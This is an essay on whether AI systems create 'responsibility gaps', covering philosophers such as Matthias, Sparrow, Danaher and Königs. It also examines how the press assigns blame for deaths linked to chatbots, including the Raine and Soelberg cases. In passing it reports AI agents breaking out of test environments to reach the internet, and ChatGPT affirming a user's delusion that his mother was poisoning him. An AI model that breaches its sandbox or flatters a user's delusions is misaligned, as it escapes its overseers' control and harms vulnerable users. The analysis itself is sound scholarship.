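An AI system can probably cause a harm for which nobody deserves blame, but this happens less often than the phrase "responsibility gap" suggests. A careless developer or user deserves blame no matter how independently the system acted. Philosophers disagree mainly about harms that occur even though everyone took reasonable care, and about whether it matters that nobody is to blame for them.

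Whenever Carro and Lagnado's bank stories included a developer, the developer had done something wrong. Suppose instead that the developer ran every test experts recommend, and the user made an innocent request and checked on the agent regularly. If the agent still emptied the accounts, it would be hard to say who did wrong.

### The argument from control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the problem. His argument, with one premise that he assumes more than defends, goes like this:

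1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and could have known the relevant facts.
2. Learning systems cause some harms that no developer, deployer or user could have controlled or foreseen.
3. The system itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for those harms.

Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but the argument is easiest to assess if "responsible" means "deserving of blame". He says little about the third premise because he is interested in the humans' side of the problem.

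According to Matthias, an ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by specifying what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. If someone burns down their house while using a candle normally, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A learning system upsets this arrangement because the manufacturer can't specify in advance everything it will do.

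Matthias traces this loss of control through several kinds of software. A programmer who writes every instruction can inspect the program and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to infer its behaviour from tests. If the network keeps learning after it goes into use, those tests go out of date. And if it learns by trial and error, some errors are part of how it works, so a better programmer would not have removed them.

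One of his examples is a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, which proves costly. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will improve overall, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. In another example, a robot pet learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child.

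Accidents without a culprit are not new. Matthias says that if a technician on Earth steers a remote-controlled Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost. He worries that such cases will become common because people will not give up machines that learn, since these can do useful things that simpler machines can't.

### Autonomous weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, also defends the third premise and draws a practical conclusion. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. This is not a targeting error. The aircraft may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would be tried for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be tried when the aircraft does it.

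If the programmers warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. The weapon's choices also reflect the programmers' work less and less as it learns from experience. Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers would eventually be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armed forces prefer to hold the officer who sent the weapon responsible. Similarly, an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will miss, and is responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but rejects it for weapons that choose their own targets, because the officer would then be held responsible for decisions that someone or something else made.

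Sparrow argues that a machine, like anything else, can be morally responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment must make its target suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot's suffering could move people as human suffering does, so that they would feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that machines will ever meet this condition.

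Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but too little moral understanding to deserve punishment. He concludes that using the weapons would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He says that killing people when no one can be held responsible treats them "like vermin".

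The comparison with child soldiers also points to a weakness in the argument. Most people would severely blame a commander who sent children to fight, partly because nobody can control what armed children do. The commander may not be responsible for each killing in the way a murderer is, but is certainly to blame for creating the danger. Someone who deploys an uncontrollable weapon may be to blame for the same reason.

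### The retribution gap

Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer to punish. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, and they tend to base the punishment on the person's guilt rather than on how well it would deter. Danaher expects robots to cause more and more harms for which neither the robots nor their makers deserve punishment. This would create a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

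Danaher holds that people deserve this kind of punishment only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. An engineer who makes an ordinary careless mistake may deserve some blame and owe compensation without meeting that standard. A retribution gap can therefore exist even where there is no responsibility gap. Large teams widen the retribution gap, because each engineer may have contributed too little to deserve a punishment that matches the seriousness of a death.

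Danaher concedes that retributivists, who think wrongdoers should suffer because they deserve to, could deny that there is a gap, since no guilty person has gone free. He is concerned that people will want to punish someone even when no one deserves it, which could lead them to punish a scapegoat.

One way to close the gap would be to make a company's senior managers answer for its robots as military commanders answer for their troops. If the rule were clear in advance, managers could take precautions or stay out of the business. Danaher worries mainly that the rule would be unfair. He mentions the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, who was executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines although communications had broken down and he was allegedly unaware of them. The rule would also be hard to apply to software developed by a scattered network of people with no one in charge.

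People might instead be content to blame the robot. Danaher warns that companies could encourage this by making robots more humanlike, and so avoid blame they deserve. Joo found that people blame an AI more when it has a name and hobbies, which suggests that this could partly work.

Other philosophers think blaming some machines could be justified. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes Christian List's proposal to treat some AI systems like companies and other groups that can bear a form of moral and legal responsibility. This denies the third premise. But a company has money to pay its victims and staff who can explain and change what it does, while an AI system has neither unless the law or its owner provides them. Punishing companies doesn't fully satisfy people's wish for retribution either. After the 2008 financial crisis, as Danaher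 noted in his earlier paper, many people wanted individual bankers punished, not just their banks fined.

### Blame for taking the risk

Many critics attack the second premise. A developer may not be able to foresee exactly what a system will do but can often foresee the kind of harm it might do, and that may be enough for blame. A drunk driver doesn't know whom the car will hit, or whether it will hit anyone, but still deserves blame if it injures someone.

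Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, describes an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle and sends it out without trying to identify or reduce the risks. It injures bystanders. She could neither control it nor predict what it would do, but she deserves blame because she should have taken more care. She would deserve more blame if she had known the risk was high, and still more if she had wanted someone to get hurt.

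Königs uses this case to challenge believers in responsibility gaps to describe conduct that would deserve blame if an ordinary machine had caused the harm, but that is excusable because the machine was autonomous. Carelessness and malice don't qualify, and he thinks nobody has clearly identified conduct that does.

This is a good reply to the broad claim that people aren't to blame for what they couldn't predict. Weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, for example, one of OpenAI's teams had noticed that agents were reaching the internet. What developers can foresee also changes over time. Now that both OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed break-ins during testing, another developer could hardly call such an incident unforeseeable.

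However, the reply doesn't show that someone is always to blame. Suppose a self-driving car kills far fewer people than human drivers do, and its developer has made it as safe as it reasonably can. The developer knows that the car will kill some people, but releasing it may still be the right decision. If foreseeing deaths were enough to deserve blame, every maker of ordinary cars would deserve it too.

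Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept this result. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) explains that Simpson and Müller compare AI to a bridge that collapses even though its builders took every reasonable precaution. Nobody is culpable, and society tolerates this. They think society should also tolerate harm from AI for which nobody is culpable, if the technology reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible, and fails as rarely as is technologically feasible. On their view, the argument's conclusion is sometimes true but not new.

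Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people are still arguing about what it means for AI. If the test is technological feasibility, engineers may end up deciding when they themselves are blameless. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions, which can be too conservative or serve the profession's interests.

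This objection suggests that people may be unable to agree on whether anyone is to blame for the harm, but it doesn't establish that nobody is. Much of the apparent responsibility gap may come from an unsettled standard of care, which courts and regulators can settle, unlike the question of whether a machine can suffer.

### Would a gap matter?

Some philosophers accept that there are harms for which nobody deserves blame but deny that this is a problem. Tigard takes this view in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). As Danaher summarises the argument, there is no gap if a human is responsible for what the machine did, and if no human is responsible and the machine can't be, it is a mistake to demand that someone take the blame. People don't complain of a responsibility gap when lightning causes harm, for example. Tigard also suggests, more controversially, that some kinds of responsibility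 may be appropriate for some machines.

Tigard's reply works only if there was no good reason to expect that a person would be responsible. Sparrow thinks there is such a reason in war, because armies owe it to the people they kill that someone be responsible for their deaths. Tigard's argument therefore seems stronger for a freak accident with a robot pet than for a machine that someone has sent to kill.

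Königs considers two reasons to worry about responsibility gaps and rejects both. The first is that people will take less care if they can't be blamed, made to pay or punished. He replies that anyone careless or malicious can still face all three, because a machine's autonomy doesn't excuse such conduct. He argues that only careful people would escape these consequences, and they don't need to be deterred.

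Königs also disputes Sparrow's argument about war. The usual rules require armies to attack only military targets, keep unintended harm in proportion to the military advantage, and use the least harmful means available. An army could follow all three while using an autonomous weapon whose actions nobody is responsible for, and it could break them under a general who is responsible. Königs adds that monuments or a minute's silence can also show respect for the dead, and that avoiding civilian deaths shows more respect than either.

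Königs is convincing about what careless people deserve, but less convincing about whether they will get it. Someone has to prove they were careless, which is harder when several companies contributed to an opaque system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that as more people have a plausible excuse, each has less reason to prevent harm. Monuments are also a weak answer to Sparrow, who thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were.

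In a later paper, Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome. He discusses tragic choices, in which any decision leaves a serious moral obligation unmet, such as when doctors had to decide which patients got ventilators early in the COVID-19 pandemic. People can tell themselves that the choice was not tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and live with the guilt. Passing it to a machine may spare everyone that guilt, but only if people accept that nobody is responsible for the result.

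Danaher makes this claim only for some choices. Even then, someone has to decide how the machine should rank patients, so the burden may move from the doctor to the designer. He acknowledges that some systems make tragic choices harder to bear. For instance, if a car must harm either its passenger or a pedestrian, a programmer may have to decide calmly in advance what a driver would have decided in a panic.

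### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has focused too much on blame. They distinguish four responsibility gaps that can arise when people use AI.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their actions to others | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for an AI-assisted diagnosis |
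| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to the public | A government that relies on a private company's AI system |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | Engineers who consider only a system's technical benefits |

These gaps can occur separately. If a careful doctor relies on a good diagnostic system and the system makes a mistake, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the patient still has reason to want an explanation. Engineers can also neglect their duties for years before anyone gets hurt.

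A responsibility gap can arise because many parties are involved, as well as because a system learns. A crash might involve a driver, a car manufacturer, two software suppliers, data from thousands of other drivers, and the agencies that regulate traffic and license drivers. Each may have a reasonable excuse even if better cooperation would have prevented the crash. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it also arises in bureaucracies that use no AI.

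Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable, but think designers can prevent others. They want organisations to make sure people at the right points in the chain know the system's limits, understand their duties and are trained to carry them out. A commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission could then deserve blame if it kills civilians, even if nobody can explain how it chose its targets. Making algorithms easier to explain is not enough, because an explanation experts work out months later could not have helped anyone prevent the harm.

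Giving a human the final say may not be enough either. Sparrow expects armies to drop this requirement as combat becomes too fast for people and enemies learn to jam communications. Even a pilot who approves every attack may depend on a computer to identify hostile aircraft. A human supervisor who can't realistically intervene is likely to end up in the moral crumple zone.

### Paying victims without finding fault

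Under strict liability, a company must pay for certain harms even if it did nothing wrong, whereas the joint and several liability that Nguyen and colleagues propose applies only to parties at least partly at fault. Danaher thinks strict liability could close most of the gap in compensation, perhaps together with rules that make one party pay for another's acts. A public insurance fund could do the same by spreading the cost more widely.

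In an ordinary negligence case, victims often have to show that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury, but Matthias thinks the maker of a learning system can't foresee such injuries. Under strict liability, the owners of the emptied bank accounts could get their money back without proving that the developer should have expected the theft.

But strict liability doesn't determine whether anyone did wrong. A developer who tested carefully for years and one who ignored warnings might pay the same amount for similar thefts, though only the second would deserve blame. If nobody investigates further, the public may learn nothing about how to prevent the next theft.

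Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that liability doesn't cover risky conduct that happens to hurt nobody, or whose effects nobody can prove, and that a rich company may pay and continue as before. They think public criticism and political pressure sometimes work better. Payment also doesn't satisfy the desire for punishment that Danaher describes, since a company can be strictly liable without having done anything that deserves punishment.

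*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether people could fill a responsibility gap simply by declaring that they take responsibility for what an AI system did. Anthropic came close to such a declaration when it promised to fix the causes of its models' break-ins as if it alone were responsible. A declaration can plausibly create a duty to explain, apologise or pay, but it is harder to see how it could make someone blameworthy if they had done nothing wrong.

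### Do ordinary people see a gap?

Many people see machines as suitable targets for punishment. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima and colleagues found that participants wanted to punish AI systems and robots for legal offences, but doubted that this would deter future offences or achieve retribution. For legal punishment to make sense, the systems would need assets to pay damages and, for criminal punishment, physical independence, but participants were unwilling to grant them either.

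Lima and colleagues call this a contradiction and see it as support for Danaher's concern about a retribution gap. But people can want to punish something without expecting the punishment to work. Danaher mentions Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a British sitcom, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. A viewer can understand the impulse without thinking the car will learn from the beating. People may also want punishment for other reasons, such as to publicly condemn what happened.

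These results show that people want to punish machines, but don't show that they see a responsibility gap. To see one, a person would have to think that a harm was serious, everyone involved had taken reasonable care, and nobody deserved blame. Most of the experiments in earlier sections can't reveal this, because someone in the story had made a mistake or participants didn't know who had. YouGov's poll about AI break-ins apparently didn't offer "nobody" as an answer.

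The closest evidence suggests that when no one is clearly responsible, people tend to blame whoever is available. Study participants gave some blame to passengers who had no control over a driverless car, and to a bank user who had only talked about his plans. In De Freitas's experiments, participants held the maker of a self-driving car more liable than the maker of an ordinary car for a crash that neither car had caused.

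One result, however, suggests that some blame may disappear when a machine is involved. Awad and colleagues' participants were lenient towards a machine that shared control with a human, but did not blame the human more to make up for it. They may have placed the remaining blame on the manufacturer, though.

### Being blamed and deserving blame

Surveys of whom people blame can't show whether a responsibility gap exists, because that depends on who deserves blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* makes this difference clear by restating Danaher's argument in steps. The first three concern whether anyone can justly be held responsible, and only the fourth, that people want to punish somebody, is about psychology. A passenger in a driverless car who could not have prevented a crash would not deserve blame even if 95% of people blamed them.

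*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* applies the same reasoning to punishment. People's feeling that someone should suffer for a harm involving a robot can't justify making anyone suffer. A sound theory of punishment might, but then people should follow the theory, and the feeling would add no further justification.

Surveys still have some bearing on the philosophy. Matthias appeals to "our sense of justice", and Königs expects his readers to agree that the negligent engineer is to blame. If most people disagreed with them, they could still be right, but they would need an argument that didn't rely on what "we" think.

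Surveys are more useful for predicting how people will react when a court or regulator punishes nobody. Danaher cites legal scholars who argue that people share fairly fixed intuitions about punishment. According to these scholars, people lose trust in a legal system that departs from those intuitions and may even take revenge themselves. Critics reply that such intuitions differ between communities and can change. If the critics are right, people may come to accept that nobody is to blame for some harms involving AI, as they do for some bridge collapses.

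Königs doesn't think the law should cater to a desire for retribution, but suggests that punishing careless and malicious people might satisfy the public's desire for justice anyway. Shutting down the AI system probably wouldn't satisfy it, since Lima and colleagues' participants expected little from punishing an AI system. A public inquiry might do more for the relatives Sparrow has in mind. It could tell them who decided to use the system, what tests those people had seen and why they thought it was safe, even if it found nobody to blame.

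## Whom does the press hold responsible for deaths linked to chatbots?

Participants in an experiment learn the facts of a harm from the researchers, but after a real death most people learn them from the news. Stories about deaths linked to chatbots usually present the chatbot's behaviour as the cause and the company as responsible. They rarely discuss other causes, partly because many of them report lawsuits in which lawyers have already chosen whom to accuse.

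### Five cases

A Belgian man in his thirties died by suicide in March 2023 after talking for six weeks to Eliza, a chatbot on an app called Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. His widow gave journalists the chat logs and said that he would still be alive if he had not used the chatbot, though the logs alone cannot prove this.

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. She alleges that he became intensely attached to one of the chatbots and withdrew from other people, and that the company sold a dangerous product without adequate safeguards. Calvert (2026) reported in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that the company, its founders and Google were likely to settle, in which case no jury would decide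 her claims.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents and OpenAI both rely on his conversations with ChatGPT in disputing who is to blame. His parents allege that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods and isolated him from his family. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI replied that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

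In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, at their home in Connecticut, and then himself. He had posted many of his conversations with ChatGPT online, and they show the chatbot agreeing with his delusion that his mother was trying to poison him. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT built his suspicions into a delusional world that took over his life. Police reports going back to 2018, before ChatGPT existed, describe alcohol problems and suicide threats.

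In February 2026, eight people died in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier because of posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly discussed whether to alert the authorities, and the company's leaders decided against it because they saw no credible or imminent plan. No one knows whether a warning would have prevented the shooting.

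In the first three cases, the user was also the victim, so blaming the user means blaming someone who has died. Soelberg and the Tumbler Ridge attacker killed other people. Under the Path Model of Blame, an intentional killer would normally get most of the blame, though Soelberg's delusions might reduce his. In the Tumbler Ridge case, unlike in the other four, critics mainly accuse OpenAI's leaders of making a bad decision rather than its chatbot of sending harmful messages, so blaming the AI would not answer the accusation.

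### How the stories are made

Many of these stories begin with a legal complaint, in which plaintiffs set out their case. It gives reporters a sequence of events, named parties and often long extracts from the chats. But the plaintiffs' lawyers write it to win the case, so it presents their side of events.

The Raine family's complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, lists three OpenAI companies as defendants, along with chief executive Sam Altman and unnamed employees and investors. ChatGPT is not a defendant, because nobody can sue software. The family's claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence, all of which concern what people at the company did.

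Lawyers also supply quotations. In Tech Justice Law's press release about the case, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), the family's lawyer Jay Edelson accuses OpenAI and Altman of putting market share before safety. According to the release, the family expects to show that OpenAI's safety team objected to launching the model Adam used. The Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’* (2025) carried a photograph of Adam and his father credited to Edelson's law firm.

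Early reports on a lawsuit usually give the company's side much less space. Fortune (2025) printed two statements from Edelson about a race for market dominance and one sentence from OpenAI, which offered its sympathy and said it was reviewing the filing. OpenAI gave its detailed answer in a court filing three months later, so anyone who read only the first reports would have missed it. Reporters are hardly to blame for this imbalance, because the plaintiffs had prepared for months and the company had good legal reasons to say little on the first day.

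Later reports may be further from the evidence. *ChatGPT Sued After Family Says AI Encouraged Young Mother’s Suicide* (Hilton, 2026), on a celebrity news site, relies on other outlets' accounts of a lawsuit over the death of a 29-year-old woman in Alabama. It reproduces many of the messages described in the complaint and ends with a statement that an OpenAI spokesperson gave to the *New York Post*.

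By October 2026, supplying such stories had become fairly routine. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new lawsuits against OpenAI in a single press release. The release opened with a bereaved parent's words and linked to material on each complaint. One lawsuit concerned Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) opens with his father's memories of him, a description of one of his paintings and photographs from the family. It also gives the father's count of how often two philosophical terms appeared in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT.

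Chat logs are strong evidence because they record exactly what the user and the chatbot wrote, but families and their lawyers usually choose which parts to release first. An outsider can't tell whether a few alarming messages are typical of months of conversation or rare exceptions. This matters in Adam Raine's case because OpenAI claims its chatbot directed him to help more than 100 times, although many good replies would not excuse a few very dangerous ones.

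The best evidence on how common this pattern is comes from *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026), a study of 71 English and French news articles about 36 cases in which a chatbot user died or suffered a mental health crisis. At least 42 articles mentioned a lawsuit. Of the 61 articles whose main evidence the researchers could identify, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, eight on family testimony, seven on a lawsuit and only one on a police or medical report.

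Of the 60 articles in which the researchers could code the company's response, 27 reported that the company had announced safety updates, 17 reported no comment, nine reported a change of policy, and only four reported that the company denied or disputed the claims. Readers may take an announcement of new safeguards as an admission that the old ones were inadequate, even if the company doesn't intend it as one.

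If no one sues, the press seldom reports a death linked to a chatbot unless a relative contacts journalists, as the Belgian man's widow did, or the police mention the chatbot. In March 2026, for example, police in the Indian city of Surat said that two young women who died by suicide had used ChatGPT beforehand. If a family never looks through the chats, or prefers to grieve in private, the public is unlikely to hear about the case. Conversations that persuaded someone to get help are even less likely to make the news. The number of reported deaths is therefore a poor measure of how often chatbots contribute to suicide.

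In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) counted eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026. They thought the states' complaints may have drawn the most headlines.

### Who acts in the headline

On 11 June 2026, a Canadian woman sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide, and three outlets reported the lawsuit differently. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) starts with the daughter's actions and then turns to her mother's lawsuit. Washenko's *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (2026) focuses on the mother's action and leaves out the chatbot. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* presents OpenAI as the target of the lawsuit and ChatGPT as the alleged source of the harm.

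The table adds four headlines about other deaths, including Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The seven headlines were chosen to illustrate differences, so they can't show which form is most common.

| Outlet or writer | Who died | Subject of the headline | Part given to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | Canadian woman | The woman, then her mother | The woman confided in it |
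| Washenko | Canadian woman | The parent | None |
| Law360 | Canadian woman | OpenAI | Aided the suicide, according to the lawsuit |
| Hilton | Alabama woman | ChatGPT | Encouraged the suicide, according to the family |
| Los Angeles Times | Adam Raine | ChatGPT | Drew him into despair, according to the lawsuit |
| Bloomberg Law, August 2025 | Adam Raine | OpenAI | None |
| Bloomberg Law, November 2025 | Adam Raine | OpenAI | Not to blame, according to OpenAI |

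The headline "ChatGPT Sued" is legally wrong, because the defendant is OpenAI. It is the only one of the seven headlines that doesn't name the company, though its article says the family blames OpenAI. The CBS headline treats the chatbot as a person more subtly. People normally confide in someone they trust, so the verb suggests a relationship without accusing the chatbot of anything.

Most of these headlines attribute the accusation to someone, but the position of the attribution varies. The Los Angeles Times headline starts with the accusation and identifies it as an allegation in a lawsuit only at the end. Vice's headline about the Belgian man, cited in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), similarly ends with "Widow Says". A hasty reader could miss the attribution in either. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, about a woman whose parents say the chatbot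 gave her dangerous medical advice, puts "Allegedly" before the chatbot's name.

Some critics think headlines about AI leave companies out of the story. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* discusses a case from January 2026, when people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of women and girls. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised. A chatbot can produce an apology whenever someone asks for one, so the apology was not evidence that anyone at xAI had accepted responsibility. *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* points out that nobody would write that a Toyota Camry had apologised for a crash.

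The criticism applies less to the headlines about deaths. Plaintiffs need a defendant who can pay, so reports of a lawsuit almost have to mention the company somewhere.

### What the articles present as the cause

Chung and colleagues also recorded the main cause each article gave for the death or crisis. They could identify one in 61 of the 71 articles.

| Main cause presented in the article | Number of articles |
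|---|---|
| The AI system's behaviour | 45 |
| The company or its design choices | 8 |
| Mixed or unclear | 6 |
| A regulatory or platform failure | 2 |

The table is about causes, so it doesn't show that the press blames the AI and excuses the company. A reporter can write that a chatbot's messages pushed someone towards suicide and still blame the company for releasing the chatbot. Chung and colleagues found that articles often framed the story around corporate negligence or gaps in regulation, and 51 of the 60 articles they could code included calls for regulation. Readers would have little reason to want a company regulated or sued if they thought only its software was at fault.

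The categories also overlap. If an article reports that a chatbot encouraged a user's delusions because its developer had weakened the safeguards, its explanation includes both the chatbot's behaviour and the company's decision. The researchers could class such an article as mixed, but they classed only six as mixed or unclear, so the 45 may include some like it.

Journalists were fairly careful in describing the chatbot's role. In 33 of 61 articles they called it "alleged", while in 14 they wrote that the chatbot had "contributed to" the harm and in only five that it had "caused" it. Of the seven articles that relied mainly on a lawsuit, six used "alleged" and none used "caused". Reporters are used to attributing legal claims and may be less cautious with a relative's account.

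Careful verbs don't help readers much if an article gives only one explanation, and just four of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned an alternative. Thirty-eight did not make clear whether the person had a history of mental illness, 12 explicitly reported one, and eight reported that there was none. Experts appeared in 48 articles, though some of those quoted were legal advocates.

Chung and colleagues classed 29 headlines as alarmist, meaning they emphasised danger or catastrophe, and 16 as neutral. Among articles where the person's age and the severity of the harm were known, 19 of 21 about minors concerned a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. These counts reflect which cases became news, so they do not show whether chatbots are more dangerous for children.

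The researchers searched for articles published since November 2022 but screened only the first 100 Google News results for each query, and all 71 articles they included appeared between September 2025 and January 2026. The sample therefore misses the first reports about the Belgian man, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, and it ends before Tumbler Ridge. The articles cover only 36 cases, so a few heavily reported lawsuits may have strongly affected the totals.

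The pattern could well be different for Tumbler Ridge, because the main facts about OpenAI in that case concern what its employees knew and what its leaders decided. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, participants blamed the developer heavily when they learned what it had done wrong. Readers get that sort of information from reports of a meeting at the company, whereas coverage based on chat logs mostly shows them what the chatbot did.

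Larger studies of AI news suggest that journalists describe AI as an actor much more often than they describe it as having a mind. They might say that a chatbot wrote, advised or encouraged something, but would seldom say that it wanted or believed something. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* found that 45.5% of articles focused on language models presented the technology as an agent, but only 8.8% used openly mental terms.

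Researchers at Iowa State University reached a compatible result when they searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for "AI" and "ChatGPT" next to verbs such as "learns", "understands" and "needs". One of them, Jo Mackiewicz, said in a News From The States report that the pairings were less frequent than earlier research and opinion pieces had suggested. According to SciTechDaily, the team thinks future work should examine whether even infrequent pairings have an outsized effect on how people think about AI. Neither of these larger studies was about coverage of deaths, in which a chatbot's messages may lead journalists to use more human terms.

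### Does human-like description move blame?

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the worry behind much of this criticism. People who talk about a self-driving car's poor judgment after a crash may blame the car and forget the company that built it. The philosopher Adriana Placani argues that describing machines in human terms can distort judgments of responsibility and trust in this way.

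Grammar can affect how much people blame a human. Petersen and Almor describe an experiment by Fausey and Boroditsky in which a woman reaches for a napkin and a tablecloth catches fire. Some participants read that she "toppled the candle", and others that "the candle toppled". The first group blamed her more and thought she should pay more, although the events were the same. Later researchers replicated the result.

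The evidence on AI is weaker. Petersen and Almor's own Dr. A.I. experiment resembles news coverage more than most experiments do, because both versions of the story named the company and mentioned that families were preparing a large lawsuit against it.

When the wording made Dr. A.I. the actor, only students with little experience of AI held the AI more responsible, whereas the reported fall in the company's responsibility was larger among students with more experience. These results don't fit a simple shift of blame from the company to its AI, which should have produced both changes in the same students.

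Mello et al. found clearer evidence that people blame an AI more when it is described as more human-like. They gave 430 people six descriptions of an AI home assistant that did good and bad things, with human-like language at a high level, a low level or absent. Participants who held the AI more responsible tended to hold the company less responsible, with a correlation of −0.68.

Mello and colleagues see this as evidence that human-like design shifts responsibility away from developers. The correlation alone doesn't establish that, because people who already think machines can be responsible may also be more lenient towards companies, however the machine is described. Their interpretation also conflicts with Joo's finding that blame on the company did not fall when participants rated each party separately. A journalist's choice of verb is also likely to have a smaller effect than a home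 assistant's human-like personality, which is a product feature.

The lack of an effect in the experiment by Hou and colleagues is limited evidence about blame, because responsibility rankings may be hard to change in one reading session, whatever the wording. The comparison group, who read alarming articles, became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and about safety testing, but did not clearly change their rankings either. The data were about five times as likely if the user's ranking had stayed the same as if it had changed, and the equivalent ratio for the developer's ranking was about three.

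No experiment appears to have tested how human-like wording in news reports of a death affects whom readers blame. A useful experiment would give people the same report under the headline "ChatGPT Sued" or "OpenAI Sued", then ask them to rate separately how much they blame the chatbot, the company and the person who died. Until then, the claim that human-like headlines protect AI companies is plausible but poorly supported. Blame probably depends more on what an article reveals about the company's decisions than on its wording.

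### The conflict with guidelines on reporting suicide

The World Health Organization (WHO) advises journalists on how to report suicides because sensational or detailed coverage can lead vulnerable people to imitate them. According to *Applying language models for suicide prevention*, the guidelines discourage journalists from mentioning suicide in the main headline, describing the person's social position or important life events, and using unsuitable images. They encourage journalists to say where readers can find help. The WHO also warns against attributing a suicide to a single cause, since there are usually several.

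This advice is hard to follow in coverage of lawsuits against chatbot companies. Of the seven headlines compared earlier, only Washenko's avoids mentioning suicide. The plaintiffs' case depends on the life story of the person who died, and the strongest evidence is often the messages that reporters following the guidelines would leave out. Hilton's article reproduces many of these messages beneath a warning about upsetting content. KQED's report includes personal details about Mathias Habib, but it gives the US crisis line number, 988, before the story begins.

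Chung and colleagues found information about crisis support in 18 of their 71 articles, or 25%. That is low, but *Media coverage of Robin Williams' suicide in the United States* examined 63 articles about the actor's death in 2014 and found that only 11% explained where to seek help, while 46% described the method. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different criteria and covered different years, but it suggests that poor compliance is a general problem with suicide reporting and did not start with coverage of chatbots.

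In *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots*, Miers (2026) says press coverage usually fixates on the chats and not on earlier warning signs or why they went unnoticed. She argues that people in the current lawsuits had shown such signs before they ever used a chatbot. Adam Raine, for example, had reportedly sought help before he turned to ChatGPT.

Families still have a serious reason to speak publicly. Adam's father, Matt Raine, said in the press release about the lawsuit, "We want to save lives." Other parents may not know that their children discuss suicide with a chatbot, and a general warning is easier to ignore than one family's experience. The guidelines are also meant to save lives, but by protecting a different reader, someone already thinking of suicide who may identify with the person in the story.

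Journalists can heed the warning against single causes without leaving out the chatbot. Edelson says that Adam would be alive if OpenAI and Altman had decided differently. Even if that is true, other things may also have been necessary for his death. An article could report that someone had been suicidal for years, that a chatbot's replies may have made this worse, and that the company had decided how the chatbot should respond to people in distress.

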